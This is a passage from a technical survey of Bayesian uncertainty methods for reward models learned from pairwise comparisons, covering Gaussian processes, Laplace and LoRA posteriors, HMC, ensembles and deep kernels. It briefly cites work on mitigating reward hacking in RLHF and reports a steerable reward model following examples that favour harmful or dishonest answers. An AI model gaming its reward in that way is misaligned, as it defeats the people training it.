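At ℓ = 0.3, the data from neighbouring temperatures have no effect on the estimate for 18 degrees, which falls back to the prior mean, below the estimates for 17 and 19. This estimate is probably poor, but its wide error bar shows that it is uncertain. At ℓ = 10, the estimate looks sensible and the error bar is almost zero. If this person dislikes 18 degrees, and its true reward is 0.5, the estimate is wrong by about 70 standard deviations. An algorithm that selects the most uncertain options for comparison would have no reason to select 18, so it might never collect the comparison that exposes the mistake. A length scale that is too long is therefore usually more dangerous than one that is too short, which mainly wastes comparisons.

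Benavoli and Azzimonti have a similar example with a simulated person who has three favourite temperatures, for exercise, work and rest. With ℓ fixed at 1.5 degrees and 19 error-free comparisons, none of which involves 18 degrees, it is unclear from the model whether 18 or 20 is better. With 40 comparisons, the model gives a probability close to 1 that 20 is better, although none of them compares the two directly. The kernel makes this inference possible, and the inference is correct here because the length scale suits the reward. They point out that a linear kernel produces a linear reward, which cannot fit three separate peaks. More comparisons would reduce the uncertainty of a linear fit without making it correct.

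The usual kernel has the same length scale everywhere, which may not match people's preferences. A driver might be indifferent between gaps of 40 and 50 metres to the next car but care a great deal about the difference between 2 and 5 metres. Missing features do more damage. If two robot trajectories have identical features, the model gives them identical rewards, and the error bar on their difference is zero even before any comparisons are collected. Suppose the robot's elbow passes close to the user's face in one trajectory and no feature records this. The user will keep choosing the other trajectory, but the model can only fit those choices as noise. The resulting uncertainty is then classed as aleatoric, although it comes from the missing feature.

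*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* uses a GP over pairs of options, rather than assuming a single score for each option as Chu and Ghahramani do. Its kernel permits circular preferences.

Finally, a good kernel does not correct a wrong noise model. Chu and Ghahramani derive the probit likelihood by adding noise to each option's reward, but multiplying the likelihoods of the comparisons assumes new noise in each comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a case where the noise persists. They gave each of 16 temperatures one fixed disturbance, as if from a draught in the house, and generated 80 comparisons from the disturbed rewards. The standard model treated repeated comparisons of the same option as independent evidence, so it fitted the disturbances as part of the reward and gave a wrong curve with error bars that were clearly too narrow. A model that included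 one unknown disturbance per temperature avoided the problem. The two models are equivalent when each option appears in only one comparison, as answers do in a typical language-model data set, so the risk is greatest in small problems that compare the same few options repeatedly.

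## Fitting a Bayesian neural network to comparisons

Suppose each weight of a reward network f(x; w) has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. If option aₖ beat option bₖ in comparison k, the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the posterior

p(w | D) = exp(−λ‖w‖²/2) × Πₖ σ(f(aₖ; w) − f(bₖ; w)) / Z,

where σ is the logistic function and Z is the constant that makes the total probability one.

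The same network scores each option separately, an arrangement called a Siamese network. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) avoids a network that takes in both options at once, because such a network could predict the winner without revealing the expert's reward function.

Evaluating the numerator for one set of weights is easy, but Z is an integral over every weight in the network, and no formula exists for it because f is nonlinear in w. Hidden layers also give the network's negative log posterior many minima, whereas Chu and Ghahramani's objective for GPs has only one. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves every reward unchanged, so a layer of ten units has over 3.6 million arrangements of the same fit. Other minima give different reward functions. Bıyık says Bayesian learning is infeasible for deep networks and gives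 this as a reason for using GPs.

Practical methods compromise by putting a distribution over only a small part of the network or by approximating the posterior over all of it.

### A Bayesian linear head

The simplest approach is to fix every layer except the last. The network then turns each option into a fixed embedding vector z, and the reward is θᵀz, where θ holds the last layer's weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for language-model reward models, describes the usual version, which combines a Gaussian prior on θ with a Laplace approximation.

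The derivation is short. In comparison k, write δₖ = zₖ⁺ − zₖ⁻ for the winner's embedding minus the loser's. The comparison adds −ln σ(θᵀδₖ) to the negative log posterior. Differentiating this once gives −(1 − σ(θᵀδₖ))δₖ, and differentiating again gives a positive multiple of δₖδₖᵀ. The prior contributes λI, so the full matrix of second derivatives is

H = Σ cₖ (zₖ⁺ − zₖ⁻)(zₖ⁺ − zₖ⁻)ᵀ + λI, with cₖ = σ(θᵀδₖ)(1 − σ(θᵀδₖ)).

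H is positive definite everywhere, so fixing the inner layers brings back the single minimum. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on that minimum, θ̂, and uses H⁻¹ as its covariance. The reward difference between any two options a and b then has mean θ̂ᵀ(z_a − z_b) and variance

(z_a − z_b)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z_a − z_b).

The factor cₖ measures how informative a comparison is. It is 0.25 when the fitted model gives even odds and 0.045 when the fitted reward difference is 3.

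Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the only comparison has δ = (1, 0), so the winner had one more unit of the first feature and the same amount of the second. The peak minimises ln(1 + exp(−θ₁)) + (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2. This gives θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ = 1/(1 + exp(θ₁)), whose solution is 0.401. The fitted probability that the winner wins again is 0.599, so c = 0.599 × 0.401 = 0.240. H is diagonal, with entries 1.240 and 1. The variance along the first feature therefore falls from 1 to 0.806, while the variance along the second stays at 1. More comparisons of this kind would reduce the first variance further but leave the second unchanged.

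To sample a reward function, one draws θ from this Gaussian and multiplies it by the embeddings, which requires using the same θ for both options. Suppose a has features (1, 3) and b has features (0, 3), and their rewards have standard deviations of 3.13 and 3.00. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the second feature, which they share, so the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.90. *RewardUQ* gives each reward its own interval and takes the largest and smallest differences the two intervals allow. With intervals of one standard deviation, the difference ranges from −5.7 to 6.5.

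Two details of the implementation also change the error bars. First, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the factors cₖ. These depend on θ, so keeping them means recomputing the whole sum whenever θ changes. Without them, each new comparison adds one fixed term. In the example, dropping them reduces the variance along the first feature from 0.806 to 0.5, as if there had been about four comparisons instead of one. A clear-cut comparison, with a fitted difference of 3, counts as about 22. Widening all the error bars by a common factor can correct for the fourfold overcounting, but not for the variation between comparisons. Second, the benchmark's formula for the peak averages the loss over the n comparisons, while its formula for H sums over them. With the same λ in both, the fitted weights correspond to a prior n times as precise as the one behind the error bars.

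The biggest weakness of a linear head is that it cannot represent uncertainty about a difference that its embedding leaves out. A Gaussian process with a missing feature has the same problem, but no one chose the embedding's features by hand, and it is hard to see which ones are missing. For example, an embedding may barely reflect a wrong date in a summary. If the error changes one coordinate by 0.01, and the two summaries being compared are otherwise alike, the prior variance of their reward difference is 0.0001. The prior then puts almost all its probability on the error having very little effect on the reward.

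The results in *RewardUQ* suggest that this matters in practice. Heads on a fixed embedding did much better when the base model was already a reward model, tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose base model, they did worse than methods that retrain the inner layers. Starting from a tuned reward model is sensible, but the head's error bars then leave out uncertainty about the embedding learned from those 26 million pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses this by putting a distribution over each answer's features as well as over the final-layer weights.

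### Laplace over low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) retrains the inner layers by training only a small number of added parameters. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, put a posterior over these adapter weights using an earlier method, Laplace-LoRA. They train the adapter on comparisons as usual, then fit a Laplace approximation with covariance matrix Σ around the trained weights. They then replace the network with its linear approximation at those weights, which makes an answer's reward Gaussian. Its mean is the ordinary fitted reward, and its variance is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the reward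 with respect to the adapter weights.

This is the linear head's formula with the gradient g in place of the embedding z, so the difference in reward between two answers has variance (g_a − g_b)ᵀΣ(g_a − g_b). Two answers with the same final embedding can have different gradients, because a small change to an inner layer might separate them. Laplace-LoRA can then give their difference in reward a nonzero variance, where a linear head gives zero.

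One can sample rewards from the Gaussian given by the network's linear approximation, or sample adapter weights and run the real network. Yang and colleagues use the linear approximation because earlier studies commonly found that it predicts better. A plausible reason is that the Gaussian over weights can put probability on weights where the real network behaves very differently from the approximation.

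The method stores one fitted adapter and a covariance. For the single matrix above, a full covariance would have 4.3 billion entries, so Laplace-LoRA uses structured approximations to the curvature, as Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Laplace-LoRA also describes only one peak of the posterior and ignores uncertainty about W₀. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also keeps its Gaussian in a small subspace of the weights, but updates it after every comparison.

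### Sampling all the weights

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is designed to sample from the whole posterior. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as the position of a ball. It gives the ball a random push, uses the slope to simulate its path, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the simulation. The usual version, the No-U-Turn Sampler, chooses the length of each path automatically. HMC outputs a list of complete weight vectors. To sample a reward function, one picks a vector from the list and runs the network with it.

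With unlimited time, the sampled weights would represent the posterior faithfully. In practice, every step needs gradients over the whole data set, and the sampler rarely moves from one peak of the posterior to a distant one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) calls Monte Carlo sampling the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks, but reports that it needs thousands of draws and is too slow with a deep reward network. The paper instead samples the weights of a linear reward, which gives a Bayesian linear head without the Laplace approximation. With N stored weight vectors, a single matrix multiplication then gives the value of a policy under all N reward functions.

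*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) reports that HMC does badly on comparisons even with small models. In the first test, the true reward is x₁ + 2x₂, the answers contain no errors, and the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. Only the ratio w₁/w₂ affects the order of the options. Wang et al. measured how well HMC learned this ratio by the correlation between w₁ and w₂ across the draws, where 1 is ideal.

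| Comparisons | Correlation between w₁ and w₂ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.85 |
| 100 | about 0.95 |

Maximum likelihood, by contrast, found a ratio close to 1/2 from 20 comparisons.

The second test uses a network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units and a standard Gaussian prior on every weight and bias. The true reward is √x + 0.42 sin(2x). After 100 comparisons, the network fitted poorly, and the posterior distribution of its last-layer weights was still almost the same as the prior. After 2,000 comparisons, it fitted well.

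Wang and colleagues blame a conflict between the prior and the data. Comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward, so the data constrain how the weights relate to each other but provide little information about their size. The prior treats the weights as independent, and according to this explanation, it takes many comparisons to overcome that assumption.

The linear test does not really support this explanation. The prior on (w₁, w₂) consists of independent Gaussians with equal variances, which favour no direction, so the data have no prior bias to overcome. HMC's remaining uncertainty is also largely justified. If the feature differences between compared options point in every direction equally often, twenty error-free answers confine the direction of (w₁, w₂) to a wedge about 17 degrees wide on average. Centred on the true direction, a wedge of that width contains every ratio from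 0.33 to 0.70. Maximum likelihood returns one ratio from the wedge, while HMC returns draws that reflect its width. The means of the HMC draws also had a ratio of about 1/2, so HMC estimated the ratio as well as maximum likelihood did.

The correlation is also an odd measure, because it comes close to 1 only when the scale is much less certain than the ratio. If a model had determined the length of the vector (w₁, w₂) exactly and its direction almost exactly, the correlation would be close to −1.

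The network may instead fit poorly because standard Gaussian weights are a bad prior for it. Each unit in the second hidden layer adds up 100 inputs, and the output adds up ten, so the rewards become very large. With the layer sizes and activation function that Wang and colleagues describe, the prior gives the reward at x = 1 a standard deviation of about 20, and a larger one further out. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of 20 means odds of nearly 500 million to 1. A common remedy is to divide the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, which reduces the standard deviation at x = 1 to little more than 1. For their ensemble, Wang and colleagues did base the range of starting weights on the number of inputs.

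This explanation is also incomplete. Multiplying every reward by 20 doesn't change which option has the higher reward, so rewards that are too large need not put the options in the wrong order, but they do make sampling harder. A small change in the weights can turn a recorded choice from near certain to near impossible, and HMC needs very short steps on such steep slopes. The network has 1,221 weights and biases. In a separate test with directly measured rewards, where HMC did work, Wang and colleagues used 50 warm-up steps and kept 50 draws. If the comparison runs were as short, the poor fit might only mean that the sampler had not converged.

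Wang and colleagues point out that scale ambiguity explains the wide error bars on the fitted curve. Each draw has its own scale, so draws that put the options in the same order can still differ in the size of every reward. They correct for this by rescaling every member of their ensemble, and the same correction would work for HMC draws.

The prior's scale and the length of the run seem more likely to have caused the poor result than the independence of the weights, but the experiments can't confirm this. Refitting the same 100 comparisons with scaled priors and a longer run would be an easy way to check. The result is a good reason not to use HMC with standard Gaussian weights on a small set of comparisons, but it is much weaker evidence that HMC is unsuited to comparisons in general. Wang and colleagues chose ensembles, which did well in their design-optimisation tests.

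### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, instead of a list of draws. Each training step samples every weight as its mean plus its standard deviation times a random number, so gradients can be used to adjust both values. The training objective favours weights that make the observed choices likely and penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the learned distribution from the prior. After training, drawing a reward function takes one random number per weight, and evaluating it on an input takes one pass through the network.

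Most versions also treat the weights as independent in the posterior, the mean-field assumption. This can produce serious overconfidence when features occur together. Suppose longer answers are always more polite, and the two answers in every comparison differ by one unit in both features. After 40 comparisons, with the longer answer winning 20, the data give much information about θ₁ + θ₂ but none about θ₁ − θ₂, whose variance should stay at its prior value of 2. The mean-field fit gives a variance of about 0.19, so the error bar on the reward of a long, rude answer would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

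The weight on the KL penalty matters just as much. Standard variational inference sets it to 1. Wang and colleagues trained a variational network on a hinge loss, which is zero once the winner is far enough ahead, and set the weight to 0.00001 to balance the two terms. A hinge loss is not the logarithm of a choice probability. The width of the resulting distribution therefore depends on the chosen weight as well as on the comparisons, and the distribution is hard to interpret as a posterior.

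Several methods apply variational inference to LoRA adapters. Samplawski and colleagues describe two of them, BLoB and ScalaBL. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each entry of A. ScalaBL needs fewer extra parameters because it samples in a space with only as many dimensions as the adapter's rank. In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) let the noise on A depend on the input. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) criticise Laplace-LoRA for correcting calibration only after training, and BLoB for its mean-field assumption. They instead control A and B through small random matrices whose distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian. These methods come from work on tasks such as question answering and image classification. They would work with a Bradley-Terry loss, but good calibration on multiple-choice questions, which have correct answers, doesn't guarantee good calibration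 on human preferences.

### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout, originally used to prevent overfitting, switches off randomly chosen units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) trains one reward network with dropout in its last layer, then passes each robot trajectory through it several times and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. This requires storing only the ordinary network and the dropout rate.

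*RewardUQ* tests a version without a separate reward head. This version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons and computes the reward from how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the original. Dropout before the final layer makes this reward vary. A comparison of two answers should use the same dropout pattern for both, for the same reason that a linear head needs the same θ.

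An ensemble stores several trained networks, and choosing one at random gives a reward sample. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that different random starting weights were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions. Some teams also train each member on a different resample of the data. The members can be whole networks, separate adapters or small heads on a shared embedding. Heads that share an embedding all miss whatever it fails to represent.

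Ensembles of reward models need a correction that other ensembles don't, because comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, and each member ends up with a different one. If two members agree about every reward difference but one scores everything 5 points higher, the standard deviation of each reward is 3.5, even though the offset doesn't affect the predicted comparisons. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero. Wang and colleagues subtract each member's highest reward among the compared options and then divide by that member's spread, which also removes differences in scale.

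Researchers disagree, mostly in their wording, about whether dropout and ensembles count as Bayesian. Samplawski and colleagues write that an ensemble in principle samples weights from the true posterior, and describe dropout as approximate variational inference. Coscia and colleagues call ensembles "implicit posterior estimation". Wang and colleagues instead present ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, and *RewardUQ* lists ensembles separately from Bayesian inference.

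The two-feature example helps settle part of this. The table below shows the results of applying each method to the same linear head and single comparison. The first row comes from numerical integration, and the ensembles have infinitely many members.

| Method | Mean of θ₁ | Variance of θ₁ | Variance of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.413 | 0.829 | 1 |
| Variational Gaussian | 0.413 | 0.829 | 1 |
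| Laplace | 0.401 | 0.806 | 1 |
| Ensemble, weights pulled towards random starting values | 0.412 | 0.683 | 1 |
| Ensemble, weights pulled towards zero | 0.401 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.1, weights pulled towards zero | 0.393 | 0.017 | 0 |

An ensemble of linear heads has no spread if every member's weights are pulled towards zero. The loss then has only one minimum, and training takes every member there instead of sampling from the distribution around it. If each member is pulled towards its own random starting weights, as in *RewardUQ*, the spread along the untested feature matches the prior. The spread along the tested feature is still too small, because every member is fitted to the same recorded choice as if the opposite choice had been impossible. Resampling the data would add some of the missing spread.

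A linear head is a hard case for ensembles. In a deep network, members with different starting weights can end up at different peaks of the posterior, while a Laplace or variational Gaussian around one peak misses the others. However, nothing ensures that the share of members at each peak matches that peak's posterior probability.

Dropout has a worse problem, because in a linear head the noise it adds is proportional to the size of each weight. If no comparison has tested a feature, its weight is zero and dropout shows no uncertainty about it. More data doesn't remove the noise on other weights either. Suppose people repeatedly compare options that differ by one unit of the first feature, and their choice probabilities match a reward difference of 2. With unlimited comparisons, the posterior variance goes to zero, but the dropout variance settles at 0.36. Dropout in the inner layers behaves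 less simply, and a method that learned the dropout rate from the data could shrink the noise. But with a fixed rate in the last layer, the spread doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble that pulls its weights towards random starting values is much closer to Bayesian.

### A distribution over the choice

A recent variant uses fixed weights and models uncertainty about z, the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers, instead of uncertainty about the weights. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a language model that reads example comparisons in its prompt before it scores two new answers. The examples show which kind of preference to apply, so the user can change the reward model without retraining it.

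The model gives each answer a utility u and a confidence score s. For answers a and b, these determine

μ = σ(u_a − u_b) and τ = softplus(s_a) + softplus(s_b) + 1,

where softplus(s) = ln(1 + exp(s)) keeps the confidence positive. The distribution over z is a Beta distribution with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. Its mean μ is the Bradley-Terry probability, and a larger τ makes it narrower. A μ of 0.5 with a large τ stands for a well-established toss-up, while the same μ with a small τ means that the model has little to go on. A single forward pass produces both numbers, so no one has to draw samples.

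Training uses a variational objective that rewards putting probability on the recorded choice and penalises the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over z. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt and λ is now a tuning constant.

This weight largely determines how confident the model should become. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single pair and with μ and τ free to take any value, the loss is smallest at τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ). With N = 1 and λ = 1, μ is 2/3, the posterior mean after one success under a uniform prior. With λ = 0.1, the value they selected, one example gives μ = 0.917 and τ = 12, and 16 examples give μ = 0.994 and τ = 162. The objective counts one recorded choice as 10 observations in the first case and 160 in the second. The network shares its weights across many pairs, so it won't reach these values on each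 one. But τ still depends on a tuning constant as well as on the evidence, so it is not a count of comparisons.

Hong and colleagues ran an ablation on a safety data set with 16 example comparisons per prompt. They reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its choices on new pairs equally often.

| Training objective | Average gap between the two shares |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with examples in the prompt | 0.27 |
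| Beta distribution, no KL penalty | 0.25 |
| Beta distribution, fixed KL penalty | 0.14 |
| Beta distribution, KL penalty weighted by 1/N | 0.13 |

The Beta distribution makes little difference until the KL penalty pulls it towards uniform. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any examples. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model prefers, so it tests μ but not τ. The main attraction is that the examples can change what the model prefers. In tests with reversed labels, up to 89% of its choices followed the reversed preference, even when the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest answers.

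## When a Bayesian neural network is a Gaussian process

The Bayesian linear head is also a Gaussian process. Its reward for an option x with embedding z is θᵀz, and θ has the prior N(0, I/λ). Sums of Gaussian weights are Gaussian, so the rewards of any set of options are jointly Gaussian, as a GP requires. Averaging the product of two rewards over the prior gives the kernel

k(x, x′) = zᵀz′/λ.

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), describes the same model in two equivalent ways, in terms of weights and in terms of functions.

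### The same error bar from weights and from the kernel

In the single comparison from the linear-head example, the winner had one more unit of the first feature. The reward difference has prior variance 1, and the curvature of the log-likelihood at the posterior peak is 0.240.

- With weights, the precision (the inverse of the variance) starts at 1, and the comparison adds 0.240. The posterior variance is 1/1.240 = 0.806.
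- With the kernel, the Laplace approximation treats the comparison as a direct measurement of the reward difference with noise variance 1/0.240. Ordinary GP regression then gives 1 − 1/(1 + 1/0.240) = 0.806.

For many comparisons, with embedding differences δₖ and curvatures cₖ, the weight route uses the linear head's matrix H. It gives the reward difference of a new pair, whose embeddings differ by δ, the variance δᵀH⁻¹δ. The kernel route gives

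δᵀδ/λ − qᵀ(G + C⁻¹)⁻¹q.

Here G holds the prior covariances δⱼᵀδₖ/λ between the reward differences that people have judged, q holds their covariances with the new difference, and C is a diagonal matrix of the curvatures. A standard matrix inversion identity turns one expression into the other.

The weight route inverts H, which has one row per feature, and the kernel route inverts G, which has one row per comparison. The route with the smaller matrix takes less computation. With 200 comparisons and an embedding of 4,096 features, that is the kernel route. With the roughly 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a data set on which *RewardUQ* trained its models, it is the weight route. If people compare the same few options repeatedly, Chu and Ghahramani's matrix, with one row per distinct option, can be smaller than either.

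The bell-shaped kernel corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features, so it has no finite H. In a head with two features, comparisons that determine both weights also determine the reward of every option, even options unlike any that people have judged. A GP with a bell-shaped kernel would still be uncertain about those options.

### Very wide networks

Once the hidden weights are random too, the reward is no longer exactly Gaussian, but it gets closer as the network gets wider. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) credits Radford Neal with proving this in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. The reward is a sum of contributions from the hidden units. If the weights are independent with mean zero and finite variance, and the variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the width, then by the central limit theorem the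 sum becomes Gaussian in the limit of infinite width.

For example, suppose a network has one layer of N rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. With Gaussian weights and no biases, the reward has an excess kurtosis of 15/N, which is 1.5 for 10 units and 0.015 for 1,000. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and it is zero for a Gaussian. Without the shrinking variance, the spread of the rewards would grow with the width, as in Wang and colleagues' test of HMC.

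*Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the result also holds for convolutional and attention networks, but that weights with infinite variance lead to a different, heavier-tailed process.

Neal's proof shows that a limiting GP exists without giving its kernel. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, worked out the kernel for certain priors and activation functions, and Lee and colleagues extended the calculation to deep networks. If σ_w² and σ_b² set the variances of the weights and biases and φ is the activation function, each layer's kernel follows from the one below:

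Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)],

where u and u′ are jointly Gaussian with variances and covariance from Kˡ⁻¹. Suppose two options have feature vectors at right angles, so a linear reward with independent weights would give them uncorrelated rewards. In a ReLU network without biases, the correlation is 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. A deeper network of this kind starts from the assumption that different options have more similar rewards.

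The exact inference that Lee and colleagues describe in this limit applies to regression. They handled image classification by treating the class labels as numbers to predict. When the data are comparisons, an infinitely wide reward network needs the same approximations as any other GP. The limit still removes the problem of many peaks, because Chu and Ghahramani's proof of a single peak holds for any valid kernel.

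The evidence on how well these kernels work is mixed. On two image data sets, Lee and colleagues found that the best infinite-width GP often beat conventionally trained networks, and that its uncertainty correlated strongly with prediction error. *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) reports bad results from using an infinite-width kernel to choose which data to label. Neither test involved preferences.

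### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The kernel of an infinitely wide network depends on its depth, activation function and prior variances. Comparisons change the estimated rewards, but not which options the model treats as similar. In ordinary GP regression with fixed settings, the formula for the posterior variance doesn't contain the measured values. With comparisons and the Laplace approximation, the choices affect the variance only through the curvatures cₖ.

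Suppose hundreds of comparisons show that a robot's speed makes no difference to a user when the robot is one metre away. A GP with a fixed bell-shaped kernel learns that speed doesn't affect the reward at about that distance, but at five metres it may be as uncertain about the effect of speed as before. A finite network can learn hidden features that ignore speed, so that speed doesn't affect its predicted reward at any distance. The network then needs fewer comparisons if speed never matters, but is overconfident if speed matters at five metres. A GP could also learn to ignore speed if it fitted a separate length scale for each feature, but it cannot combine the existing features into new ones.

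Some researchers have modified the infinite-width limit to keep feature learning. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* mentions versions in which only some layers become infinitely wide. *Flexible Infinite-Width Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) uses a "deep kernel machine", a modified infinite-width model that can still learn representations. Linearised Laplace and deep kernel learning instead take their features from a finite-width network.

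### Linearised networks

Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, prove an equivalence for trained networks of finite width. They start with a Laplace approximation at the trained weights and drop the terms that contain second derivatives of the network, a simplification called the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. The resulting Gaussian over weights is exactly the posterior of a linear model whose features are the gradients g(x) of the output with respect to the weights. With prior variance 1/λ, the corresponding GP has the kernel

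k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′)/λ.

This kernel is the neural tangent kernel multiplied by 1/λ. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues applied to language-model rewards, uses the same construction but takes gradients only with respect to the adapter weights.

A network with one hidden unit shows why the choice of weights matters. Let the reward be v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), with λ = 1. Suppose training on comparisons between options that differed only in x₁ ended at v = 2, u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0. The table gives the kernel's variance for the reward difference between two options that differ by one unit in a single feature, before the model conditions on the comparisons.

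| Weights treated as uncertain | Options differ in x₁ | Options differ in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer (v) | 4 | 0 |
| Hidden layer (u₁ and u₂) | 4 | 4 |
| Both layers | 8 | 4 |

The hidden unit's weight on x₂ is zero only because no comparison has tested x₂ and the prior pulled the weight there. A distribution over the last layer alone fixes that weight at zero, so it rules out any effect of x₂. Including the hidden weights in the distribution restores the uncertainty about x₂, and comparisons that differ only in x₁ do not reduce it.

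The equivalence depends on the Gauss-Newton step. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that this step is exact if the network is linear in its weights or if every residual is zero, where a residual is the recorded result minus the model's prediction. Khan and colleagues expect it to be accurate when the network fits the data well. Residuals are rarely zero for human choices. If people choose a over b 70% of the time and the model predicts exactly that, the residual is 0.3 when they choose a and −0.7 when they choose b. These residuals average to zero, so the terms dropped by the Gauss-Newton step cancel over repeated comparisons of the same pair. When each pair appears only once, the cancellation depends on the network behaving similarly on similar pairs.

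Khan and colleagues' GP predicts transformed targets, so its predictions differ from the network's. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) keeps the network's output as the mean and takes only the covariance from the GP. The choice between the weight and kernel routes arises here too, with weights in place of features. Even a small adapter has tens of thousands of weights, so the kernel route is preferable for a few hundred comparisons.

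Unlike the infinite-width kernel, this kernel reflects features that the network has learned. But the comparisons are used twice, first to train the weights that define the kernel and then to narrow the posterior under it. The error bars don't account for any very different features that training could have found instead.

### Deep kernel learning

*Deep Kernel Learning* (2015) combines a neural network with a Gaussian process. The network h(x; w) turns each option into a short list of features, and a standard kernel k compares those features, so the covariance between two rewards is k(h(x; w), h(x′; w)). The weights w have single fitted values, so the uncertainty comes from the Gaussian process.

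Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, list several ways to train a deep kernel model. One can pretrain the network and freeze it, pretrain it and then adjust it by maximising the GP's marginal likelihood, or use that objective to train the whole model from scratch. With a frozen language model, the first option differs from a Bayesian linear head only in the kernel on top of the embedding. The other two let the comparisons change which options count as similar.

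Researchers disagree about whether the marginal likelihood prevents overfitting when it is used to choose thousands of network weights instead of a few length scales. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk argue in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) that maximizing it can overfit even worse than ordinary training. In their regression analysis, tuning the overall scale of the kernel makes the term that measures fit to the data constant. The remaining terms then favor making the data points as correlated as possible. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) goes further, arguing that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the network can map data points arbitrarily close together.

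Wilson and colleagues reply that the best scale depends on the kernel and the data, so the fit still influences every other setting. Otherwise, they point out, fitting an ordinary GP would always produce huge length scales and almost straight lines. This is a fair objection to the derivation, but it doesn't show that flexible networks are safe, and Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit.

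With comparisons, the marginal likelihood is a probability, so it cannot grow without limit, but it can still be higher for a network that memorises the results. Suppose 20 people are each given a different pair of options and choose by flipping a coin. A kernel that treats all 40 options as unrelated gives the recorded choices a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A sufficiently flexible network can map every winner to one point and every loser to another, which leaves a single unknown reward difference. If that difference has prior variance 1 and the noise is scaled as in the one-comparison GP example, the probability of the recorded choices is 1/21. This is about 50,000 times higher, although the choices were random. For a new pair that the network maps to the same two points, the model predicts the result with 95% confidence.

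A single length scale cannot do this, because changing it moves all the options closer together or further apart at once. This supports Ober and colleagues' warning for small sets of comparisons, whether or not their derivation holds. They found that a full Bayesian treatment of the network weights can avoid the overfitting. Wilson and colleagues suggest maximising a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores predictions of some of the data given the rest, and report that it helps most on smaller data sets. Freezing a network that was not trained on the comparisons also prevents this kind of memorisation.

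### A comparison on controller tuning

Hirt, Suwanto and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control*, compared three probabilistic models as the number of inputs grew. The task was to tune a controller for a simulated cart carrying a pole. The controller plans by minimising a cost function that includes a small neural network, and the inputs were mostly that network's weights. After each trial, the model predicted how well untried settings would perform, and an algorithm used these predictions to choose the next trial. The models learned from direct measurements of performance, not from comparisons.

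One model was a GP with a Matérn kernel, which resembles the bell-shaped kernel but allows rougher functions. The others were a finite-width BNN, fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and an infinite-width BNN. Hirt and colleagues ran each search 21 times and included random search as a baseline.

| Inputs | Matérn GP | Finite-width BNN | Infinite-width BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
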